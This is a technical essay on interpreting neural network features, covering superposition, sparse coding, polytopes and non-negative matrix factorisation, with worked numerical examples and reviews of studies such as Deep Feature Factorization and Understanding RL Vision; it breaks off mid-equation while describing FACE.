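A weakness of the experiment is that its hidden ReLU did nothing useful for the task. When the experimenters gave the hidden layer a bias, training made all the biases positive so that the neurons behaved linearly. So they trained other networks to compute the absolute value of each input, which does need a ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Without superposition, this takes two neurons per feature. The networks learned to compute absolute values for more features than that limit allows, so superposition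 can support at least simple computation as well as storage.

Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". They fixed the number of features in advance and trained their networks to reproduce all of them. An image classifier only has to get the label right, and it may discard most of what a photograph contains. Whether it has more features than filters also depends on what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admit is slightly circular. By that definition, nobody can count InceptionV1's features by examining that network alone.

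### Polysemantic filters without superposition

A filter can be polysemantic without superposition if the feature directions are rotated relative to the filters. Suppose a layer has two filters and represents only two features, cats along (0.8, 0.6) and cars along (−0.6, 0.8). Both filters react to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular, so projecting onto them recovers each feature's strength exactly. Rotating the axes by about 37 degrees would give each feature its own coordinate.

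A layer that ends in a ReLU can't output −0.6, but it can mix features in other ways. If cars give (0, 1) instead, the second filter outputs 0.6 for a cat and 1 for a car. If a₁ and a₂ are the outputs of the two filters, the strength of "cat" is a₁/0.8 and the strength of "car" is a₂ − 0.75a₁. There are still two features and two filters, so a list of two directions is enough.

Whether this second case is superposition depends on the definition. Elhage and colleagues require that the matrix WᵀW can't be inverted, as happens when features outnumber dimensions, which rules out the cats and cars. Klindt and colleagues include the cats and cars because they count any linear representation in which some features are not at right angles.

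A computation may also need mixtures of its inputs. For example, a layer can multiply two quantities x and y by using the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4. Some of its neurons would then respond to the sum and others to the difference, because the layer needs both to compute the product. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both and might call them all polysemantic, but splitting the sum and difference into x and y would only describe the layer's input.

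Finally, the researcher may have missed what the images have in common, as Cammarata believes happened with the V shape. Top images that seem unrelated are therefore compatible with superposition, a rotation, a useful mixture or a poor description. To establish superposition, a researcher has to show that the layer represents more separate features than it has filters.

### When the features can be recovered

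If the features are in superposition, researchers need a way to extract them. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) combines existing results into a theory of when they can do so. In this theory, a network trained to classify recovers the underlying features up to a linear mixture. Researchers then separate the mixture with a method that finds sparse explanations. Finally, they test how well people understand the results to check whether the separation worked, since nobody has a list of the true features for comparison.

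Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) give the details in an earlier version of this argument, *From superposition to sparse codes*. They assume that each photograph arises from a list of hidden variables, such as whether there is an elephant or a pink ball. The world turns these variables into pixels, and the network turns the pixels into activations. Both steps are highly nonlinear, but Klindt and colleagues claim that together they are linear, so that an elephant adds roughly the same vector to the activations whatever else is in the picture.

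They illustrate this with a vision transformer, a type of image network. The activation vector for a picture of an elephant plus the vector for a picture of a pink ball comes close to the vector for a picture of both. The same was true of photographs of a dog and a cat. Over ten examples, the match in activation space was clearly better than the baseline (p < 10⁻⁵), but adding the pixels gave no such improvement (p ≈ 0.88). Ten examples are too few to establish a general law, but the contrast with the pixels suggests that the network contributes to this additive pattern.

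The theoretical support comes from a theorem that Reizinger and colleagues proved in 2024. The theorem assumes that training reaches the best possible value of the usual classification loss, that the data come from a process whose hidden variables lie on a sphere and form clusters, and that there are exactly as many hidden variables as neurons. Real training may not reach that optimum, and nobody knows whether photographs come from such a process.

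For the second step, Klindt and colleagues use compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from a shorter list. If a network has M neurons and N features, of which at most K are active at once, recovery is possible with high probability when M is larger than a constant times K log(N/K). Ignoring the constant and using natural logarithms, 10,000 features with 20 active at once need about 124 neurons. Doubling the number of features raises this only to 138, while having 150 of the original 10,000 active at once raises it to about 630. A layer of 512 filters might therefore represent a very large number of features if few are active together.

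The two steps still rest on conflicting assumptions. The theorem covers as many features as neurons, but compressed sensing is only needed when there are more features than neurons. The theorem also puts the hidden variables on a sphere, with most of them non-zero, whereas compressed sensing needs most of them to be zero. Klindt and colleagues list both gaps among the limitations of their framework. Their framework is a plausible route from activations to features, but nobody has proved that both steps work under one set of assumptions.

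The basic guarantee is also hard to apply in practice because it assumes that the researcher already knows each feature's direction, and in a trained network those directions are what the researcher wants to find. Sparse coding estimates them by alternating between two steps. It holds the directions fixed and looks for a few strengths that reproduce each activation vector, then holds the strengths fixed and improves the directions. The first step is slow and can settle on a wrong answer.

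A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a long list. It replaces the search with a single calculation, ReLU(Wy + β), where y is the activation vector and W and β are learned weights. O'Neill and colleagues proved in 2025 that this calculation can't achieve the best possible recovery, so the network may have clean features even if a sparse autoencoder returns messy ones. It is also risky to infer from clean results that the autoencoder has found the network's true features. The final check assumes that true features are easier to understand than mixtures of them, but a network may have learned features that people find hard to understand.

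### Regions instead of directions

So far both sides have assumed that features are directions, but some information doesn't fit this picture well. If a network represents a blue triangle and a red square by adding the vectors for "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square", a blue square and a red triangle give the same total. Klindt and colleagues call this the "binding problem" and leave it open. The network needs additional features for the combinations, or some other way to represent which colour goes with which shape.

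Black and colleagues raise the more general objection, which concerns the scaling of activation vectors. Suppose two later neurons compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(a − 3) from an activation a. Doubling a from 2 to 4 changes their outputs from (2, 0) to (4, 1), which points in a different direction.

Each later ReLU neuron divides activation space into a part where it is on and a part where it is off. Together, these neurons divide the space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within one polytope, the rest of the network multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, so a direction has the same effect throughout. Crossing a boundary switches one neuron on or off, which changes the effect slightly. Black and colleagues therefore propose groups of neighbouring polytopes as the units of meaning. They give each polytope a code with a 1 for every later neuron that is on and a 0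 for every one that is off.

They tested three predictions. The first was that a direction with several meanings runs through several regions that each have one meaning. When they grouped nearby activation vectors in InceptionV1 and the language model GPT2-small, most groups had a single meaning, such as one type of animal. The second was that boundaries should be denser between photographs of different classes than between photographs of the same class. This was true in a trained InceptionV1 but not in an untrained one. The difference was small, though it grew towards the output.

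The third prediction matters most for the dispute because it concerns the range over which a direction keeps its meaning. If polytopes define that range, the predicted class should change where a scaled vector crosses many boundaries. When Black and colleagues shrank the vector, they found dense boundaries, with a peak about halfway to zero. When they enlarged it, the class often changed even though there were few boundaries. Enlarging the vector also changed the predicted class from cougar to cheetah, so polytopes poorly explain the example that motivated them.

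Black and colleagues' own results also give some support to directions. In both networks, the directions they found with non-negative matrix factorisation mostly had one meaning across many polytopes, even where single neurons had several. The objection therefore seems to limit how far a direction can be trusted without showing that directions are the wrong unit. A serious practical drawback of polytopes is that their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues say they aren't sure the benefits of polytopes outweigh the drawbacks, and they don't yet know how to use them to break activations down into features that people can understand independently.

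## How non-negative matrix factorisation finds combinations

The directions that Black and colleagues found to keep one meaning across many polytopes came from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a method of data analysis. Chemists used it in the 1990s to work out which substances a set of samples contained. It became widely known in 1999, when Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung applied it to photographs of faces and it picked out noses, ears and eyes, as Fu, Huang and colleagues recount in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018). Researchers who apply NMF to neural networks hope it will find meaningful groups of filters, as it found meaningful groups of pixels in the photographs.

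### From a block of activations to two small tables

NMF starts from a table A with one row for every position and one column for every filter. A layer with 14 × 14 positions and 512 filters gives 196 rows and 512 columns for one photograph, and each further photograph adds another 196 rows. The method then approximates A by the product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ SD

D has k rows, one for each factor, and each row holds a weight for every filter. S has k columns, which hold the strength of each factor at each position. Every activation vector is therefore approximately a sum of the rows of D, multiplied by the strengths in the matching row of S. No number in S or D may be negative. (Many papers call the tables W and H, and some put the positions in columns.)

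To find S and D, the usual version of NMF minimises the squared error

‖A − SD‖² = Σᵢⱼ (Aᵢⱼ − (SD)ᵢⱼ)², with S ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0.

With six factors, S and D together contain 4,248 numbers, compared with 100,352 in A. A researcher can reshape each column of S into a 14 × 14 grid to get a heatmap of where that factor is active, and can use each row of D as a direction for feature visualisation. A code notebook accompanying *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses the Lucid software library to do this with six factors for a photograph of a dog and a cat, and with five for a photograph of flowers.

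ReLU layers suit NMF because their outputs are never negative. The product of two non-negative tables can't contain a negative number, so NMF can't reproduce negative activations. This makes classical NMF unsuitable for the residual stream and for many language models, but not for image networks with ReLUs. An EPFL thesis, *Evaluating and Interpreting Deep Convolutional Neural Networks via Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, relies on the ReLU to apply the method directly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) are therefore too sweeping when they conclude, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that negative values make classical NMF unsuitable for network activations.

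### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three filters. The first responds to dogs' ears, the second to both dogs and cars, and the third to wheels. Four positions give the activation vectors below. Two factors, (2, 1, 0) for dogs and (0, 1, 2) for cars, reproduce them exactly.

| Position | Activation vector | Strength of dog factor | Strength of car factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
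| 2 | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 2, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |

The ambiguous filter outputs 2 at both position 3 and position 4, so nobody could tell the two positions apart from that filter alone. The factorisation attributes the whole output to the dog at position 4, but splits it equally between the dog and the car at position 3. NMF therefore lets a filter belong to several groups and divides its output between them at each position.

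Other methods fit the same product with different constraints, as *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) explains. For instance, k-means clustering gives each position exactly one factor, with a strength of 1. Position 3 would then need its own "dog and car" cluster, and position 4 would need a "strong dog" cluster.

### How the algorithm works

Gillis (2014), in *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, notes that finding the best S and D together is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But finding the best S for a fixed D is a manageable least-squares problem, and so is finding the best D for a fixed S. Almost all algorithms therefore alternate between updating the two tables.

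The best-known rules come from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. In the notation used here they are

S ← S ∘ (ADᵀ) / (SDDᵀ)

D ← D ∘ (SᵀA) / (SᵀSD)

where ∘ and / multiply and divide entry by entry. In the rule for S, the numerator is the dot product of each real activation vector with each factor, and the denominator is the same dot product for the current approximation. If the approximation contains too much of a factor, the ratio is usually below 1 and the strength shrinks. If the approximation is perfect, every ratio is 1 and nothing changes. The numbers start out positive and the rules only multiply them by ratios of non-negative numbers, so they never become negative.

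For example, suppose D is already correct but the algorithm starts with strengths of (1, 1) at position 1. The approximation is then (2, 2, 2) instead of (2, 1, 0). The real vector's dot products with the dog and car factors are 5 and 1, while the approximation's are both 6. The update multiplies the strengths by 5/6 and 1/6, giving about 0.83 and 0.17, and the squared error falls from 5 to 0.22. The next update gives 0.96 and 0.10, with an error of 0.05. With further updates, the strengths approach the correct answer, (1, 0).

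Lee and Seung proved that these updates never increase the error. The updates don't guarantee the best possible factorisation, and runs with different random starting values can produce different factorisations. An entry that reaches exactly zero stays there, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Gillis points out that this can happen even where a positive entry would improve the fit, and describes simple repairs, such as resetting these entries to a small positive number.

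Zeros make the factors much easier to read. The constraint holds an entry at zero when the error would fall if the entry went negative. Factors therefore often leave out some filters completely, even though the squared error does not reward this.

### Reading the strength of a factor

The rows of D are writing directions, so using them to read a factor's strength can give the wrong value, as in the two-filter example of Kindermans and colleagues. Position 2 contains no dog, but its dot product with the dog factor is (0, 1, 2) · (2, 1, 0) = 1, which gives a dog strength of 0.2 after dividing by the factor's squared length, 5. At position 3, the same calculation gives 1.2 instead of 1. Both errors occur because the two factors share the ambiguous filter.

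The remedy is to solve for all the strengths together. For an activation vector a, we look for the non-negative numbers s₁ and s₂ that minimise

‖a − s₁(2, 1, 0) − s₂(0, 1, 2)‖².

This gives the correct values, (0, 1) at position 2 and (1, 1) at position 3. It also works for new photographs, with D held fixed.

When neither strength would come out negative, each factor's strength is the dot product of the vector with a separate reading direction for that factor. For the dog factor this direction is (5, 2, −1)/12, whose dot product is 1 with the dog factor and 0 with the car factor. It has a negative weight on the wheel filter, although the dog factor has zero weight there, because activity in the wheel filter suggests that some of the ambiguous filter's output comes from a car. If a strength would come out negative, the others have to be adjusted. For the vector (0, 0, 2), the two reading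 directions give −0.17 for dog and 0.83 for car, while the best non-negative answer is 0 for dog and 0.8 for car.

In these noise-free data, half the ear filter's output also equals the dog strength exactly. A researcher would need to check whether one of a factor's filters already measures the concept on its own before treating the factor as evidence that single filters are inadequate.

The difference also affects the icon for each factor, which Lucid makes by optimising an image in the direction of that factor's row in D. In this example, an image of a car would score above zero on the dog factor, so an icon may include things that only share a filter with the factor.

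### Principal components can cancel

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard alternative. It looks for k perpendicular directions that reproduce the data with the smallest squared error, usually after subtracting the average activation vector, and places no restriction on signs. For the first three positions of the example, the two components point along (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1), whether or not the average is subtracted first. Without the subtraction, they give

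- dog: (2, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1) + (1, 0, −1)
- car: (0, 1, 2) = (1, 1, 1) − (1, 0, −1)
- both: (2, 2, 2) = 2 × (1, 1, 1).

The fit is perfect, as it was with NMF, but neither component represents a dog or a car. One represents roughly "there is something here", and the other "more dog than car". At the car's position, the component (1, 1, 1) gives the ear filter an activation of 1, and the other component subtracts it. Lee and Seung say PCA's representation "uses cancellations to generate variability".

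In NMF, factors can only add activation, so no factor can cancel what another has added. If a factor includes the ear filter and is active at some position, the approximation must have some ear activity there. If the ear filter is actually silent at that position, this increases the error, so NMF tends to group filters that fire together.

No approximation with k directions has a lower squared error than PCA, so NMF can at best equal its accuracy. Standard software also computes PCA quickly, and raising k adds new components without changing the old ones. NMF's sums are easier for people to follow because nothing cancels, but a later layer can use negative weights to subtract one filter's output from another's. We therefore can't judge from readability alone which description is closer to what the network does.

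### Several answers can fit equally well

Suppose the activation vectors at every position are non-negative mixtures of (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2). These two vectors then give an exact factorisation, but so do (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), since

(2, 1, 1) = ⅔ (3, 1, 0) + ⅓ (0, 1, 3)

(1, 1, 2) = ⅓ (3, 1, 0) + ⅔ (0, 1, 3).

We can therefore build anything from the wider pair that we can build from the original pair. Pairs in between, such as (5, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 5), also work. The choice of pair affects the interpretation. A position with activations (2, 1, 1) contains one feature under the original factors, but two features in a ratio of two to one under the wider ones. Each of the wider factors leaves out a filter that the original factors included.

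In general, for any invertible k × k matrix Q,

SD = (SQ)(Q⁻¹D).

If the tables could contain negative numbers, every Q would give another exact solution. Non-negativity rules out any Q that would put a negative number in either table. A Q that only reorders the factors or rescales them by positive amounts is always allowed. These changes are harmless, so mathematicians call a factorisation unique if no other Q is allowed.

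The factorisation in the dog-and-car example is unique in this sense. Positions 1 and 2 each contain only one factor, so any replacement factors must be at least as far apart as the originals to reproduce those positions. But the originals can't move any further apart without making a weight negative, because the dog factor already has zero weight on the wheel filter and the car factor has zero weight on the ear filter.

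The same holds for any number of factors if each one has at least one position where it appears alone and at least one filter that no other factor uses. Both conditions are necessary for this argument. Barez and colleagues write that NMF has a unique answer if every feature appears in at least one sufficiently pure example, but that isn't enough for plain NMF. Even if the data in the second example included (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) themselves, the factors (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) would still fit. An algorithm restricted to factors found at pure positions would return the original pair, but only because of that restriction.

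Most data sets don't have both pure positions and pure filters, according to *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022). A weaker condition called "sufficiently scattered" also guarantees uniqueness. It requires, roughly, that the rows of S spread out far enough to surround a cone that touches every side of the non-negative region, and that the columns of D do the same. With three factors, six positions with strengths of 3, 1 and 0 in every possible order are spread widely enough, even though no factor appears alone. With two factors, the condition still requires pure positions and pure filters.

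According to *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022), the two tables rarely both meet the condition in practice, because typically only one has enough zeros. In an image network, S might well be sparse, since most patches show only a few things, but D would fail the condition if most factors used most filters. The theorem also assumes an exact factorisation in which k equals the rank of A (the number of independent directions in the data), while real activations need an approximate one.

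Researchers usually respond by adding a preference to the objective, but different preferences can select different answers. In the second example, a penalty on non-zero weights in D favours (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), because each contains a zero. Minimum-volume NMF favours the factors that enclose the data most tightly, which are (2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) if the data include pure positions. Researchers need a reason from outside the factorisation to prefer one pair over the other.

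*Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan, 2025) shows this ambiguity in a data set called Swimmer, which has 256 black-and-white pictures of a figure with a backbone and four limbs. Each limb can be in four positions, so we would expect 17 parts, one for the backbone and 16 for the limb positions. NMF did find the limbs, but it attached pieces of the backbone to them, and how much of the backbone each limb got depended on the random starting values. The backbone is in every picture, so the data don't show that it is a separate part. A filter that responds to almost every patch could cause the same problem in a network.

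### Choosing the number of factors

The factors that NMF finds in the same activations depend on k, which the researcher picks. For the three positions used in the PCA comparison, the best factor with k = 1 is proportional to (1, 1, 1), a broad mixture that merges dogs and cars. With k = 2, two narrower mixtures replace it, one for dogs and one for cars. With k = 3, the three filters themselves are an exact solution, with no mixtures.

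There is no generally accepted rule for choosing k. Gillis lists three common approaches: trying several values and keeping the one that works best for the purpose, looking at how quickly the error of PCA falls as components are added, and asking an expert how many parts to expect. Minimising the error of NMF can't determine k, because the lowest achievable error never rises as k increases. If the aim is to compress the data, S and D must hold fewer numbers than A. For a single photograph in the 196 × 512 layer, this limits k to 141, which is still far more parts than a person would want to inspect.

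Khalafyan and colleagues propose a more principled test for images. For each pixel in each image, they compare its share of the image's total brightness with its share in each factor, which is itself a small image. They increase the number of factors, k, until every pixel's share in every image falls within the range of its shares in the factors. This gave 14 factors for Swimmer, fewer than its 17 parts, and 26 and 30 for two sets of face photographs. With k near these numbers, the factors were stable when the researchers changed the random starting values or added noise.

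This kind of stability is worth checking in a network too, though it would only show that the algorithm keeps producing the same answer. Khalafyan and colleagues factorised pixels, not activations, so we also don't know whether their test would give a sensible k for a layer of filters.

### NMF still depends on the filter axes

NMF combines filters, but it still depends on the filter axes. If we rotate a layer's activation vectors, the principal components simply rotate with them. Rotation will usually make some activations negative, though, and NMF can't reproduce negative values. Even if a rotation kept every activation non-negative, NMF could give a different answer, because the limits on D would be in a different place relative to the activations. The pair (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) is the widest possible choice only because a filter's weight can't go below zero.

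NMF gives zero on each filter axis a special role, which is reasonable for a ReLU layer because zero has a special role in the network too. Reordering the filters affects neither the network nor NMF. Rescaling them doesn't affect the network if the later weights compensate, but it can affect NMF. If we double one filter's output, an exact factorisation remains exact once we double that filter's weights in D. In an approximate factorisation, however, the same proportional error on that filter now counts four times as much, so the best factors may change. Researchers who apply NMF to raw activations therefore implicitly give more importance to filters with larger outputs.

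Single filters are also always a possible solution when k equals the number of filters. We can set S = A and let each row of D contain a single 1, so that each factor is one filter and the error is zero. In a small example from Gillis, restated in terms of filters, four positions have the activation vectors (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The three single filters reproduce these vectors exactly, and so do the three mixtures (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

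One person could therefore describe each of the first three positions as containing two single-filter features, and another could describe each as containing one feature that involves two filters. Squared error doesn't distinguish between these descriptions, and sparsity doesn't help much. The single filters need fewer non-zero weights in D (3 against 6), but the mixtures need fewer non-zero strengths in S (6 against 9), so both total 12. NMF doesn't settle whether the features in this example are single filters or combinations.

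When NMF has fewer factors than there are active filters, it will almost certainly return combinations of filters. If each of six factors consisted of a single filter, together they could reproduce only six of the 512 columns of A and would leave the rest at zero. The combinations may therefore reflect only the choice of a small k, and other tests are needed to show that they are meaningful.

Using more factors than filters doesn't help plain NMF find features in superposition. One factor per filter is already enough to reconstruct the activations with zero error, so more factors can't improve the fit. A researcher who wants more factors than filters has to add another requirement, such as allowing only a few factors to be active at each position.

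NMF also uses only activations, not the weights of the later layers. It will therefore combine two features that always appear together into one, even if the network processes them in completely different ways. Doumanoglou and colleagues contrast their own method with such approaches because its search uses both the activations and the later layers.

### When a feature lowers a filter's output

The factors in D can only add activity. Suppose two filters both output 1 on plain fur, and stripes raise the first filter to 2 and lower the second to 0. The plain patch gives (1, 1) and the striped patch gives (2, 0). Perhaps the most natural description is a fur feature along (1, 1) plus a stripes feature along (1, −1), even though no activation is negative. NMF can't return (1, −1) as a factor, because one entry is negative. It could return (1, 1) and (2, 0), which fit both patches exactly, but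 then the striped patch would appear to contain no fur.

This restriction applies only to writing directions. Solving for the strengths can still involve subtracting one filter's output from another's, as in the direction (5, 2, −1)/12. In the cat-and-car example from the case for combinations, the reading direction for cats is (1, −1), and the corresponding writing direction is (1, 0), which NMF allows.

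Semi-NMF allows negative weights in D but still requires the strengths in S to be non-negative. It can therefore describe stripes as (1, −1), and it also works for layers with negative activations. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) describes a simple algorithm that alternates between solving an ordinary least-squares problem for the directions and a non-negative least-squares problem for the strengths.

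Allowing negative weights makes the solution less definite. In the dog-and-car example, NMF has a unique solution because the wheel filter's weight in the dog factor can't go below zero. Semi-NMF has no such limit, so the wider pair (3, 1, −1) and (−1, 1, 3) fits just as well, as do infinitely many still wider pairs. More generally, Gillis and Kumar proved that for almost all non-negative tables, semi-NMF can match the error of the best approximation with k unrestricted directions, by a simple transformation of that approximation. They ask whether semi-NMF of non-negative data "really make[s] sense", and suggest adding structure, such as sparse strengths. Without such structure, semi-NMF has little advantage over PCA for a ReLU layer.

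In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) apply semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of language models, whose activations can be positive or negative, with k between 100 and 400. In each direction, they keep a fixed percentage of the neuron weights, those with the largest absolute values, and set the rest to zero. Each direction is then a group of relatively few neurons, some with positive weights and some with negative ones.

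Limiting the number of neurons in a direction again assumes that the original neuron axes are special, because a direction that involves ten neurons would generally involve all the neurons in the layer after a rotation. The neuron axes are also useful in practice. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, so the weighted sum of these vectors gives a group's combined contribution. Shafran and colleagues can add that sum to the stream and observe how the model's text changes.

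## What has been found with non-negative matrix factorisation

Researchers began applying NMF to the activations of image classifiers in 2018, at first to make a layer small enough for a person to look at. Later they used it to find parts of objects in large sets of photographs, to explain a classifier's predictions and, in the form of semi-NMF, to steer language models.

### One photograph at a time

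*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* presented an interface for exploring GoogLeNet in which a few NMF groups replaced tens of thousands of neurons. The interface computed new groups for each photograph and, according to the paper, the groups from one image would not work well on another. A group can therefore reflect a coincidence in one picture. If the only dog in a photograph wears a red collar, filters for fur and for red may end up in the same group, even if the network does not otherwise connect the two.

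The article describes its groups as more meaningful than single filters or neurons. It also says that NMF groups seem "more independent and semantically meaningful" than groups from a factorisation that allows negative numbers. It says the second claim is based on the writers' experience, and it gives no measurements for either claim. The choice of network may also have made the groups easier to understand. The article used GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and a group of filters that all detect floppy ears would be easy to understand even if the grouping added nothing.

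The article suggested also factorising gradients or attributions. Factorising the activations shows what the network detected, factorising the gradients shows what would change its output, and factorising the attributions shows what caused its present output. The article estimates attributions by multiplying each activation by its gradient.

One variant also accounts for each filter's estimated influence on a later layer. Suppose a filter has an activation of 6 at some position, and two thirds of its estimated influence goes to a "dog" group in the later layer and one third to a "car" group. The method splits the 6 into a 4 and a 2, puts them in separate columns, and factorises the resulting larger table. The filter can then join different groups at different positions, depending on what it contributes to there. The article describes this as unlikely to be the best way to link layers.

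### Parts that recur across photographs

In *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018) stacked the activations from a set of photographs into one table and factorised it. Each factor has the same filter weights in every photograph, so its heatmaps show which regions the network represents similarly. They mostly used the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, a classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

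In a set of photographs of a gymnast, a single factor covered most of her body. Two factors separated her midsection from her limbs, three separated her arms from her legs, and a fourth picked out the beam. Non-negative matrix factorisation also found parts of pyramids and the Taj Mahal, neither of which is an ImageNet label, and it worked with as few as five photographs.

Collins and colleagues conclude that the activations form a hierarchy, with clusters for parts inside clusters for objects. This is a reasonable description, but it gives no reason to treat any one level as the network's own. Using three to five factors gave the best match to human part labels, but that number depends on how finely people divided the objects when labelling them. With three factors for motorbikes, two split the wheels into top and bottom halves, which were not labelled as separate parts.

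To score a factor, Collins and colleagues turned its heatmaps into a mask that kept the top quarter of values across the set. They then calculated the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the mask and the labelled part, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. Because the mask is always this large, factors that find small parts score lower than they should. If a wheel fills 5% of the pictures and the mask fills 25%, the score can't exceed 20%, even if the factor is strongest exactly on the wheel. The aeroplane factor that consistently found wheels scored badly, which Collins and colleagues attribute to the coarseness of the heatmap.

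Most of these tests favoured broad factors, because a factor's label included every part that its mask covered by more than half. One elephant factor covered the torso, back and head, so it was labelled "torso/back/head" and scored 58%. The score shows that the factor roughly follows the elephant's outline, but not that it stands for one concept.

The test on cows and horses is more convincing. Collins and colleagues named the three factors after looking at heatmaps for only five of about 140 images, then scored them on the full set. For cows, the factors scored 41% for the head, 59% for the neck and torso, and 22% for the legs. A model trained on labelled parts scored 42%, 61% and 31%. The gap was wider for horses, especially for the head, where the factor scored 29% and the trained model 47%.

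Collins and colleagues also used a single factor to draw a box around the object that a set of photographs had in common. Over the 20 object classes of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard test collection, the box was right 42.9% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. It was right for 79% of cats but only 4% of chairs. They note that a single factor can pick out the background instead of the object.

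These results show that combinations of filters can locate objects and parts without any labels, but not that they do so better than single filters, because the comparisons were with other segmentation and localisation methods. The factors matched the labelled parts about equally well across the VGG family, but clearly less well in ResNet-101.

The method is still used for segmentation. *Segmentation by Factorization* (2024) applies it to medical images of tissue and assigns each position to the factor that contributes most there. This gives a clean map but loses one of NMF's advantages, that several factors can be present at the same position. Position 3 of the dog-and-car example would have to be labelled either dog or car, even though both factors have a strength of 1 there.

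### Blinding a game-playing agent

Heatmaps don't show whether the network uses a factor. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, came closer to testing this. (Nick Cammarata now defends single neurons.) They trained a small convolutional network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player jumps over buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates a new level each time, so the network can't succeed by memorising levels.

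They ran a few thousand frames through the network and applied NMF to the third of its five convolutional layers. As in Deep Feature Factorization, all frames shared the same factors. They labelled 16 factors by hand after looking at the patches that activated each one most. Some labels, such as "coin", were clear, but others were less so. Three mentioned the left end of a platform, and one was "buzzsaw obstacle or platform".

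Beyond the first layer, optimised images for this network were featureless clouds of colour, and optimising along NMF directions instead of single filters made no noticeable difference. *Understanding RL Vision* concludes that top patches give some meaning to the different directions, but warns that a limited number of patches may not give the complete picture for any of them. This supports using off-axis directions as a tool, but does not settle whether they are the right directions.

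As a causal test, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights by hand so that it would no longer react to one feature, either buzzsaws or enemies moving left. They then recorded how many of 10,000 levels the agent failed and what it had collided with.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
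| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits were well targeted. Collisions with buzzsaws became about 34 times as common, while other failures hardly changed. Failures from enemies moving right rose after the second edit, possibly because enemies in the game can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a clear heatmap, because the analysis predicted which mistakes the edited agent would make.

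In the last row, Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, which then failed because of them on 32.20% of levels. The edit raised these failures from 0.37% to 12.76%, only about 39% of the increase caused by making the buzzsaws invisible. The most they reached by repeating the procedure, without harming the agent's other abilities, was about 50%. They infer that the feature they found is only one of the ways the network detects buzzsaws.

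The same article has some evidence that NMF doesn't make features look interpretable when they aren't. Hilton and colleagues trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two researchers rated eight features of each agent. On average, they rated 20% of the features as interpretable for agents trained on 100 levels and 84% for agents trained on 100,000. NMF returned factors in every case, so the difference must come from the networks. The agents trained on few levels also generalised badly, completing about 63% of new levels, compared with 99% for those trained on the most.

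We shouldn't rely too heavily on these ratings. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, the two researchers' ratings were 52.5% and 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen. They also rated a feature lower if the agent's predictions depended on irrelevant background objects, so the ratings partly measured how sensibly the agent played.

### Explaining a classifier's predictions

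Other methods look for the concepts a network associates with a particular label, such as "rabbit". ACE, an early one, cut photographs into segments and clustered the segments' activations. ICE (2021) replaced the clustering with NMF. CRAFT (2023) applies NMF to the activations of cropped pieces of photographs, and can split a concept into narrower ones by factorising it again. CRAFT ranks the concepts with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the network's output comes from varying each concept's strength.

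Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, object that the factors in ICE and CRAFT are fitted only to reproduce the activations. Minimising squared error gives more weight to filters with large, variable activations, whether or not those filters affect the prediction.

A factorisation can approximate the activations closely and still change the classifier's output substantially. Suppose two filters have activations (10, 0) for one photograph and (10, 1) for another, and the classifier ignores the first filter. Its score is 8 times the second activation, minus 4, which gives a probability of 2% for the first photograph and 98% for the second. With one factor, the best approximation is roughly (10, 0.5) for both photographs. This captures 99.75% of the total squared activation, but the classifier would give both photographs a probability of about 50%.

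FACE adds a penalty for changing the predictions. In the notation used for NMF earlier, it minimises

½‖A − SD‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(SD)), with S ≥ 0 and D ≥ 0,

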